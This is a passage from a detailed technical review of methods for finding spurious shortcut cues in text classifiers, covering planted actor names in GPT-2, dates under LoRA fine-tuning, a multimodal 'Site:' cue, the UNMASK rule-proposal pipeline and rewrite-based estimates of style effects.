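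Training-feature attribution's lead over integrated gradients is much less certain. Each method had only nine results, or about three per artifact. If the students' scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard error of the difference between two methods' averages would be about 14 points. Training-feature attribution led integrated gradients by 15 points and instance attribution by 43. The study therefore supports the claim that highlights help, but not the claim that highlights in training reviews are better than highlights in the test review.

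The results are also uncertain because methods and artifacts were paired at random for each student, so one method may have been paired with the easier artifacts more often. Students also spent about two minutes longer with training-feature attribution and tried more texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that working from training reviews requires more interaction with the model. Some of the extra success may therefore have come from students' experiments with the model rather than from the highlights.

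The students had an advantage over a developer because the researchers told them that the artifacts were correlations between the sentiment of the training reviews and the presence or absence of specific words. A developer doesn't know in advance that there is an artifact, or that it consists of words.

### Test sets that already contain the artifact

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set. Training-feature attribution starts from test predictions, and it can only trace a shortcut back to the training data if some of those predictions rely on it. Building either HANS or the user study's test set required knowing about the artifact, since HANS consists of examples where a model can use the overlap shortcut, and the planted words appeared throughout the user study's test reviews.

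The relevant examples would be much rarer in ordinary data. A sample of 100 reviews like those Ebert and colleagues examined would contain about ten with a rating, and a sample of 100 SNLI pairs would contain about two with a negation. A token that scores highly in two examples out of 100 could easily be missing from a list of the most frequent top-scored tokens.

The experiments on tweets and yes/no questions got around this by focusing on misclassified examples from ordinary test sets. This works for cues that often mislead the model. But a test set from the same source as the training data usually has the same artifacts, so the shortcut mostly gives the right answer there. For example, a review containing "8/10" is usually positive, so the classifier will usually get it right, and few such reviews will appear among the errors. This procedure is therefore most likely to miss the most dependable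 shortcuts in the training data.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that annotators could build challenging validation sets by working interactively with the model, but leave the question of feasibility to later research. Annotators who fooled the model would already have partly identified the shortcut, so attribution would mainly help to trace it to particular words in the training data.

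## Actor names in a GPT-2 sentiment classifier

A cue may be too rare to stand out in a test set but decide the prediction whenever it occurs. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, studies this problem using actors' names in IMDB reviews and a fine-tuned GPT-2 classifier. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model that processes text only from left to right.

The researchers planted the names in pairs, with one actor mainly in positive reviews and the other mainly in negative ones. A name is a more realistic cue than "zeroa" because film reviews normally name actors. They also varied how often a name occurred (its frequency) and how consistently it appeared with one label (its purity). The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted perfectly predicted the label and appeared in about one in six training texts.

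### The effect of a rare name

To find out whether the classifier relies on a name, the researchers put it into reviews of the opposite sentiment and measured how far accuracy falls:

drop = accuracy on the original reviews − accuracy with the opposing name

In an example from Eshuijs and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews fell by 33.14 percentage points when each review mentioned the actor associated with positive reviews. This means that a net total of about a third of the reviews went from right to wrong. The drop is good evidence that the classifier relies on the actor's name, because the opinions in the reviews stayed the same.

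The drop in accuracy grew with both frequency and purity, but even very rare names had a large effect. At a frequency of about 0.3 per cent, accuracy on negative reviews fell by between 24 and 51 points, depending on the pair of actors. GPT-2 may already have associated some of the names with praise or criticism, or the differences may partly reflect chance in training. A result from a single pair of names could therefore be off by a factor of two. The paper gives this frequency in one place as "0.03% (72 reviews)", but 72 of 24,862 reviews is 0.29 per cent, which matches the 0.3 per cent it gives elsewhere.

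An ordinary test set would hardly reveal such a cue. If the names were equally rare there, a sample of 1,000 reviews would contain about three of them.

Word counts could still reveal the cue. For a name that occurs in 72 reviews, all with the same label, the z statistic from Gardner and colleagues is 8.5, well above their threshold of about 5. If only 80 per cent of those reviews shared a label, it would be 5.1, and at 70 per cent it would be 3.4. PMI with add-100 smoothing would do much worse, giving the name only 0.34 bits out of a possible 1 even when all 72 labels match. But neither statistic can show that the classifier learned the cue.

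### Heads that read the name

The researchers then looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible for the effect. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every available token and passes on a weighted mix of information from them.

To locate the important parts of the model, one can run it on two reviews that differ only in the actor's name and save the activations, the numbers that each part computes. One then copies a single part's activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's prediction moves towards that of the first, the part carries information about the name.

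The swaps showed that early layers enrich the representation of the name, which presumably includes adding what the model learned about it in fine-tuning. A few attention heads in later layers then use this representation to push the prediction towards a label. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because it happens before the model has processed the complete input.

A circuit is a group of parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. One can test a circuit by swapping only its activations and comparing the effect with that of changing the name itself. If changing the name shifts the gap between the two labels' logits by 2, and swapping only the circuit's activations shifts it by 1.2, the circuit reproduces 60 per cent of the effect. The researchers' circuit reproduced 57 per cent in one case and 69 per cent in the other. The remaining 43 and 31 per cent took other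 routes through the network.

Disabling the heads reduced the accuracy drop from 30 points to 6, or by 80 per cent. This is higher than the circuit's 57 to 69 per cent, but the two measures needn't agree. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the boundary between the labels, so a weakened effect may remain but change very few predicted labels.

### Head-based token attribution

The new attribution method follows from this mechanism. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, one can divide its push towards a label exactly among them. Head-based token attribution does this for the heads that carry the shortcut. In symbols, with H for the set of chosen heads,

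score(i) = Σ aₕ(i) · (oₕ(i) · d), summed over the heads h in H

The weight aₕ(i) is how much head h attends to token i. The vector oₕ(i) is what the head would output if it attended only to that token, and d is the direction in the model's representation that separates positive from negative sentiment. The score is therefore how much the heads attend to a token, multiplied by how far the information from that token moves the prediction.

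Suppose one head gives an actor's name a weight of 0.6 and the word "film" a weight of 0.3. If the product oₕ(i) · d is 2 for the name and 0.1 for "film", their scores are 1.2 and 0.03. The name's score is then 40 times as large, although its attention weight is only twice as large. Lopardo and colleagues found that a token can have a high attention weight and no influence on the output. Multiplying the weight by oₕ(i) · d addresses this problem.

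Earlier layers have already mixed information from other tokens into a token's representation by the time a late head attends to it, as in the study by Du and colleagues. A high score for a surname could therefore partly reflect the first name, or a phrase such as "the dreadful" before it.

### Comparison with LIME and integrated gradients

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether each method gives higher scores to the planted names than to other names. They used two measures:

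- **AUROC**, the area under the ROC curve, is here the probability that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen other name.
- **Cohen's d** is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation. It keeps growing as the groups move apart.

LIME matched head-based token attribution on AUROC, and integrated gradients scored lower than both. Head-based attribution had a larger Cohen's d, so it separated the two groups more widely.

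The two measures can differ because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a Cohen's d of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 and a d of 4 to 0.998, after which AUROC can barely improve. A wider gap between the groups makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging names as suspicious, but for a developer who reads names from the top of a ranking, LIME would be about as good.

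The result for integrated gradients resembles its mediocre performance on BERT. The mask token was the best baseline there, but GPT-2 has no mask token. The comparison did not include gradient norm, the best method for BERT in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

Once the heads are known, the new method is much faster than LIME because it gets every quantity in the formula from a single pass through the model. LIME needs a pass for each altered copy of the text. The paper gives the number of copies as 3,000 in the main text and 1,000 in the appendix, so the exact speedup is unclear. Finding the heads takes many more passes, but a developer only has to do it once per model.

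The swaps that revealed the heads also require knowing a shortcut in advance, because they compare reviews with different planted names. Heads that respond to actors' names may not respond to a rating or a stray formatting mark, so a developer who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut would need another way to choose heads.

The comparison is also easier than discovery because it only involves names that the researchers had already marked as candidates. In a real review, a method has to rank a planted name against "awful", "masterpiece" and a couple of hundred other tokens, many of which should score highly. A method could get an AUROC of 1 by ranking every planted name above every other name, yet still put no planted names among the five highest-scored tokens. Hits at 5 would have tested this. The AUROC shows that LIME and the new method can help someone who already suspects actors'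 names work out which ones matter.

### Single dates in fine-tuning data

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most of the other models in these experiments are about as old. Most of the evidence from larger models concerns whether they learn planted cues rather than whether attribution finds those cues.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an honours thesis at Brown University, covers models from 22 million to 24 billion parameters. Most of the experiments use LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Their size depends on a setting called the rank.

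In the simplest experiment, every training text of one class contained a date at a random position. A date was then inserted into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

| Training data | Texts assigned to class 0 | Texts assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date therefore controlled at least about 98 per cent of predictions. This is less surprising than the effect of a name that appeared in 0.3 per cent of reviews, because the date was perfectly predictive.

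For the other experiments, Mateos Salles mostly reports the gap between accuracy on test texts with dates and accuracy on the same kind of texts without them. The dates agree with the labels here, so a model that relies on them does better when they are present. The gap can't exceed the model's error rate on clean texts. With IMDB reviews, heavy injection and the lowest LoRA rank, the gap was 20.1 points for the smallest model and 0.95 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The larger model may have relied less on the dates, or it may have made so few errors on clean reviews that it had little room to improve. Putting the dates into reviews of the opposite class, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with names, would have distinguished these explanations.

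The largest model, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, had a gap of 12.3 points after training on data in which half of the texts in one class contained many dates. Its accuracy on clean reviews must therefore have been below 88 per cent, which is poor for such a large model. It may have done poorly because it learned to use the absence of dates, which token attribution can't highlight. If the classes were equally common, two-thirds of the training reviews without dates belonged to the other class.

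Most of the experiments also varied the date from text to text, and the models learned to associate dates in general with a class. A simple word count would miss this pattern, since each date might occur only once or twice. Attribution scores could still rank a date highly in each text, but a developer counting the top-scored tokens across a corpus would have to group the dates to see it.

### Detecting the dates by attention

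The thesis proposes a way to detect such cues from attention weights. If a model relies on one token, its attention should concentrate there, which lowers the entropy

E = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention on token i. Entropy is zero when all the attention is on one token and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when attention is spread evenly over n tokens. Mateos Salles suggests that a dataset may contain a shortcut if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95 per cent of the entropy for the other. An earlier paper on the same experiments, by Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), *LoRA Users Beware*, lists this rule among its key findings, while the thesis calls it a small heuristic.

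The four published examples come from one attention head of the smallest model, which has 22 million parameters. They all compare the same two reviews, a positive one with planted dates and a negative one without them.

| LoRA rank | Planted dates | Entropy with dates | Entropy without dates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 6.627 | 7.584 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 10% of the tokens | 6.895 | 7.595 | 0.91 |
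| 64 | One | 7.045 | 7.619 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 10% of the tokens | 7.211 | 7.653 | 0.94 |

All the ratios are below 0.95, but the reviews differ greatly in length. As printed, the positive review with one date has about 190 tokens and the negative one about 310, so their maximum entropies are roughly 7.6 and 8.3. A model that spread its attention evenly over each review would have a ratio of about 0.92 and would trigger the alarm without any shortcut. At rank 64 with one date, both entropies are between 92 and 93 per cent of their maximum, so length explains nearly all of the difference. At rank 1, attention is still somewhat more concentrated in the review with the date after adjusting for length.

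A fairer test would compare the same review with and without the date, over many reviews and for models with no planted cue. The rule also relies on a difference between the classes, so it could miss a pair of cues like the actors' names, where each class has its own cue and attention might concentrate equally in both. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the token. To find it, a developer would have to read the attention weights, which Zhou and colleagues found unreliable for planted articles.

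### A "Site:" line in a multimodal classifier

The most direct recent evidence on attribution comes from Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Which Modality Decides?*, they trained a small network on top of Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model, to recognise images of handwritten digits paired with short text records. In 2 per cent of the inputs, a line beginning with "Site:" revealed the label. When this line contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed it 77 per cent of the time. The researchers then kept only the conflicting inputs on which the classifier had followed the line, so a low score could not mean, as it could in the earlier tests, that the model had relied on something else.

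They measured how well each method's highlights matched the planted line by intersection over union, which is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. A method that marks all three words of a line and two words elsewhere scores 3/5, or 0.6.

| Method | Overlap with the "Site:" line |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.24 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.31 |
| MultiViz | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.62 |
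| EAGLE | 1.00 |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 1.00 |

KernelSHAP is similar to LIME but weights the altered copies differently. It did much better than gradient times input here, as LIME did on average for BERT. The last method, which Hasić and colleagues introduce, got a perfect score partly because of the test's design. It edits text one line at a time and the cue was exactly one line, so it scores 1 whenever it chooses the right line. A method that scores single tokens loses points for every word of the cue it misses.

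Gradient times input also failed a simpler test, on a classifier that needed only the text. It assigned 77 per cent of the total attribution to the image and identified the text as the more important input in only 12 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for KernelSHAP. Anyone who uses either method on a multimodal model could easily look for the shortcut in the wrong place.

Counterfactual modality attribution searches for small edits to the image and the text that change the prediction. It then restores the original image, the original text or both, and records the log-odds of the original prediction each time. Suppose the log-odds are −2 with both edits, −1.5 with the original image restored, 3 with the original text restored, and 3.6 with both restored. The text contributes 3 − (−2) = 5 and the image contributes 0.5. Restoring both raises the log-odds by 5.6, and the remaining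 0.1 is an interaction between them. A developer can inspect the text edit to see which line changed the prediction.

The method can also select inputs for inspection when no cue is suspected. It compares the three contributions for each input with those for a reference group and flags unusual combinations. The "Site:" line raised the text's average share of the attribution from 41 to 73 per cent. With a threshold meant to flag the most unusual tenth of inputs, the method caught 74 per cent of those on which the classifier had followed the line, and raised no false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag a fifth, it caught 81 per cent and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of inputs without a shortcut.

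These figures come from at most 15 inputs per group. The percentages for the text cue are consistent with 14 inputs, each run three times. If the method caught 74 per cent of 14 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 90 per cent.

This procedure suits rare cues because they make an input look unusual. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may look typical and escape detection, whereas counting top-scored tokens over a corpus can miss rare shortcuts. The procedure also requires a cue to change the balance between image and text. An actor's name would not change that balance in a text-only classifier, so a developer would need some other profile to compare. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, or roughly two to three weeks for a dataset the size of the film reviews.

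## Proposing shortcuts with a language model and testing them by editing

Most of the methods so far give a person highlighted words, training examples or edits, and leave the person to work out the pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts with candidate patterns instead. A language model proposes them as short programs, statistical tests discard most of them, and edits to the text show whether a classifier depends on the rest. This procedure looks for many of the same cues as token attribution without scoring tokens.

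### One negation rule from proposal to verdict

GPT-4o received 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposed 625 surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. One returns true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not", "none", "nothing" or any of 16 contractions such as "isn't".

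A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each rule's results against its description and sent faulty rules back to GPT-4o for correction. After this step and the removal of near-duplicates, 172 rules remained.

The statistical filter uses the odds ratio, the odds of a label when the rule is true divided by the odds of that label when the rule is false. The published figures for the negation rule imply that it was true for about 158 of 500 held-out contradictions and 139 of the 1,000 other pairs. The odds ratio is therefore (158/139) / (342/861), or about 2.86. Negation is much more common in this data than in SNLI, where it occurs in about 3 per cent of contradictions.

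Ravuru and Srivastava first test each rule on 70 per cent of the pairs, where it needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant result after correction for the number of tests. It must then meet both conditions on the other 30 per cent. They also drop rules that are true for more than 90 per cent of a label's examples, merge rules that tend to be true together, and keep the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

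The previous checks examined only the data, while the next one examines the classifier's errors. Among pairs that are not contradictions, it compares how often the classifier predicts "contradiction" with and without a negation. A model that relies on negation should make this mistake more often when a negation is present. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the check excluded none of them. Passing is also weak evidence that a model relies on negation, because negated sentences may simply be harder to classify.

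Finally, GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The program checks that the rule is false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. A classifier counts as using a rule if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. For the negation rule, BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 points on average across 421 edited pairs, and RoBERTa's also fell significantly.

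### Why the edits have to keep the label

The masking checks on tweets counted every changed prediction as a sign that the classifier used the masked token. That works badly for negation, because removing "not" often changes the correct label too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses two probabilities to describe how a cue affects the correct label. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question.

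A director's name is low in both necessity and sufficiency, while negation is high in necessity and low in sufficiency. A changed prediction is therefore a warning sign for the name but not for the negation. Rewriting the pair so that it remains a contradiction without the negation avoids this problem, but usually requires changing more than the cue.

An example from Ravuru and Srivastava also shows how a rewrite can change too little. The premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form. The hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited hypothesis, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The program accepts the edit because "cannot" is not among the rule's 21 words, although it is a negation. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid swapping listed words for synonyms, but the program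 can't enforce this. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", tests with such edits underestimate its reliance on negation.

Edits that change the correct label could exaggerate the measured effect of a shortcut. One person checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that 45 had kept the label. If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs and BERT recognised this, its probability of contradiction would fall by up to 100 points on those pairs. That would lower the average by up to 10 points, more than the 7.9-point drop for the negation rule. All five failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", so label changes probably contribute less than this. But BERT's results on individual negation pairs have a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, so a minority of pairs with large drops may account for much of the average.

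BERT had also trained on the original pairs but not the edited ones. It may be more confident about a text it has trained on than about any paraphrase of that text. Paraphrases that kept the negation would have been a good control for this.

### Ten rules, two classifiers

The table lists the ten rules that passed the statistical filter. The drops are averages over three training runs. They appear to be BERT's, since the rules RoBERTa did not use had effects below 3 points on it.

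| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's pairs (%) | Pairs edited | Drop (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
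| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
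| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Opposed absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six, but these counts overstate the number of separate shortcuts. Three rules measure word overlap, and all six contradiction rules involve negation or absolutes. In the example about temples, "all" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis made four of the rules true at once. GPT-4o removes such cues together, so the drop measured for each rule reflects their combined effect. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the drops as upper limits on what each cue contributes.

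The last rule has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but the example is poor because the published percentages are consistent with the rule being true for only six of the 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. One more such pair with a different label would have cut the odds ratio to about 5.

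The evidence from testing the models is equally weak. Edits lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as for the plain negation rule, but there were only 27 edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that the test had a power of 0.34, meaning it would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. That figure is consistent with a significance threshold of 0.05. At the procedure's own threshold of 0.01, the chance is only about one in seven, and reaching 80 per cent power would take roughly 120 pairs. It is still unclear whether either model uses the pattern.

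RoBERTa's result for "no" or "none" after a premise with "there", "was", "is" or "are" supports the principle much better. The odds ratio of 5.39 is computed from the data, so it is the same for any model trained on them. Yet edits to 78 pairs lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. Because both models were tested on the same edits, this result also suggests that few of the edits changed the correct label. Every pair that fits this rule also fits the plain negation rule, which RoBERTa did use. RoBERTa may respond more to "not" and the contractions than to "no", but nobody has tested this.

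Two models can both count as users of a shortcut but differ greatly in how much they rely on it. On HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailments, BERT was right 9.5 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 80.5 per cent, yet both count as users of all three overlap rules. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* tested BERT and a larger version of RoBERTa on HANS and on ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, and found that the choice of test pairs also matters.

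| Accuracy on non-entailments with high overlap (%) | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

Many HANS pairs depend on passives or adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI. Some errors on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar constructions rather than a preference for overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that their pipeline rediscovered the known NLI biases independently. However, the prompt to GPT-4o gives word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule may compute, and GPT-4o's training text very probably included papers on negation in NLI. A repeat with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, also recovered overlap, negation and length, but that rediscovery may not have been independent either.

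RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, provides better evidence that the proposals can go beyond published artifacts. In one part of the set, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 3.60). There was no classifier to test in this case, so the finding concerns only the data.

### Sentiment words and missing ratings

The procedure confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment classification. The statistical filter kept ten rules each for SST2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of opinion words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Their average odds ratios were 4.94 for SST2 and 5.14 for IMDB, both higher than the ratio for negation in MultiNLI. Five of the SST2 rules and eight of the IMDB rules were true often enough to test by editing, and BERT used none of them. The average drops were 0.26 points for SST2 and 0.67 points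 for IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, because sentiment words express what the classifier should detect. In an appendix, they also suggest that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. That doesn't follow from the test. An edit that removes "terrible" from a negative review has to leave the review negative, for example by changing "the acting was terrible" to "the acting made me want to leave". A classifier that merely counted complaints would call both versions negative. IMDB reviews are also long enough that other complaints usually remain after the edit.

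The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words when the text expresses the same opinion in other ways. BERT might still misclassify "nowhere near as terrible as I had feared" because of the word "terrible", so by the strict standard of Gardner and colleagues, the test could miss a real fault.

The experiment is more useful as a control for false alarms. If any rewriting by GPT-4o made BERT less confident, the drops should have appeared here too. But the experiment used only one random seed, and it can't show that the procedure would detect a real sentiment shortcut. A planted token or a film rating would have tested that.

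None of the ten IMDB rules mentions a numeric rating. The appendix lists only the final ten, so GPT-4o may have proposed a rating rule that the filter removed. But the filter should have kept a rule for low ratings. If such ratings occurred in 9 per cent of negative reviews and 1 per cent of positive ones, the rule's odds ratio would be 9.8, compared with 6.67 for the strongest rule on the list. The 9 per cent figure is realistic, because Ebert and colleagues found ratings in about a tenth of the reviews that their classifier labelled negative.

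A possible explanation is that GPT-4o didn't see the labels. It could easily have proposed "contains a rating out of 10", which is true for both "2/10" and "9/10" and so may not correlate with either label. Splitting that rule into low and high ratings would have recovered the cue, but the procedure has no step for this.

Here the language model has to supply the domain knowledge that Eisenstein requires. GPT-4o proposed "excellent" and "awful" even though it was instructed to avoid patterns that are essential to the task. The statistical filter can't correct such a mistake, because the words that matter most to a task usually correlate strongly with its labels.

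### Which list helps a toxicity classifier most

The main comparison with other ways of finding cues uses CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identity groups. The comparison measures worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups formed by dividing the comments that mention each identity into toxic and harmless ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the same correction for each list of cues. They froze all of BERT except its last layer and retrained that layer on a sample in which each combination of cue and label was equally common. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

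| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 58.97 ± 1.32 |
| PMI, top ten words | 64.80 ± 6.91 |
| Language model alone | 65.10 ± 4.21 |
| PMI with the statistical filter | 68.19 ± 0.85 |
| UNMASK | 71.84 ± 1.94 |

The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identities, missing only "male" and "female", although the procedure never used the identity labels. This coverage helps explain UNMASK's lead, since the measure depends on the identity group the classifier handles worst.

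The lead over filtered PMI is still uncertain, since an ordinary t-test with three runs each gives a p-value of about 0.07. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of discovery, which Ravuru and Srivastava intended it to do, because the 71.84 comes from nine rules that passed an additional editing test. With all ten of UNMASK's rules, the figure is 70.67. That difference of about one point is well within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence here that testing the rules by editing improved the correction.

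The order reverses under a different correction, product of experts. This trains a small model on the cues alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so that the main model relies less on those cues. With this correction, UNMASK's rules gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.96 per cent and the PMI words gave 69.34. For all eight identities, UNMASK's rules made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the average of the three simpler lists. Average accuracy over the 16 groups differed by less than 0.6 points between the methods. The ranking therefore depends on both the quality of the list and how the correction balances false alarms against missed toxicity.

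A similar test on NLI gives another reason not to judge a list by the accuracy it produces. Training BERT by product of experts with single words chosen by PMI raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 60.5 per cent, and using UNMASK's rules instead raised it to 63.8. A list of single words can't express overlap between two sentences, so much of the improvement evidently doesn't require finding the responsible cue.

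The toxicity results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation for the sentiment results. Removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest drop for any rule. Insults express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion, so by the same reasoning the procedure should have rejected the rule. The edits may have made the comments milder, although a reviewer judged that 49 of 50 kept their label. BERT may instead depend heavily on explicit insults and miss hostility in politer language, which would be a weakness. We can't tell from the drop alone which explanation is right.

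The paper compares UNMASK with PMI and with the language model alone, in both the main text and the appendices, but not with token attribution. Attribution could plausibly have found the identity terms and the insults, since these are single words, and probably the negations too, but it would probably not have found hypothesis length or word overlap. UNMASK could be compared directly with the method of Wang and colleagues, given a second corpus without the same shortcut.

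### Style and topic

A rule has to be computable from the text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes many cues of style, topic and meaning, which can mislead classifiers badly. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted several such cues and measured how much they harmed classifiers.

For style, they had Llama 2 rewrite restaurant reviews and short emotional messages in formal or casual language, or in imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For topic, they took beer reviews that rate mouthfeel and added text about the beer's aroma or appearance. The style or topic was correlated with particular labels in the training data. One test set kept this correlation and another reversed it.

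| Cue | BERT's accuracy, association kept (%) | BERT's accuracy, association reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or casual style, restaurant reviews | 60.8 | 41.5 |
| Formal or casual style, emotional messages | 89.1 | 30.2 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway, emotional messages | 73.7 | 18.7 |
| Aroma or appearance, beer reviews | 78.8 | 66.4 |
| Opinion of the aroma, beer reviews | 91.2 | 69.5 |

Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable to shortcuts. On emotional messages in formal or casual style, the macro F1 score, which averages performance over the labels, fell from 0.74 to 0.42 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On opinions of aroma, the score fell by 0.23 for Llama 3 but by 0.03 for the older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

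Zhou, Tang and colleagues also applied SHAP, a token attribution method that averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. They used it only for cues that are particular words. When "honestly" was associated with high ratings in the training reviews, its average score for five stars was 1.58, while other tokens averaged about zero. Formal style is spread across the vocabulary and grammar of a whole review, so it may not give any single token a score that stands out this much.

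Rules can capture parts of a style. A rule that looks for "dost" or "thine" would identify some of the imitation Shakespeare, but removing those words would leave most of the style in place. A language model can instead rewrite the whole text in another style, which tests the cue without a rule. Someone must still first suspect that style is a cue, and the rewrite may also change other properties of the text.

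Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for these side effects. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers, but the method works for any model that turns text into a number. They rewrite each text twice, once to change the property and once to change it back. If R is the model's score, x a text with the property, x₀ the first rewrite and x₁ the second, the two possible estimates of the property's effect are

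single rewrite: R(x) − R(x₀)

double rewrite: R(x₁) − R(x₀)

Both texts in the second comparison have been through GPT-4o, so changes it makes in either direction should cancel. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews beginning with a vowel, then measured the effect of the initial vowel, which should be about zero. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.

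They found a smaller difference with a sentiment classifier. As they made long IMDB reviews more likely to be positive, the single-rewrite estimate of length's effect drifted slightly below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

UNMASK compares edited texts with the originals, so its estimates resemble single-rewrite estimates. Putting the cue back into each edited text would remove some of the influence of GPT-4o's wording and of BERT's familiarity with its training pairs. But this correction assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting and that they simply add to the model's score. Neither assumption is safe for negation, because removing a negation while keeping a contradiction usually takes more rewriting than inserting one, and a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise.
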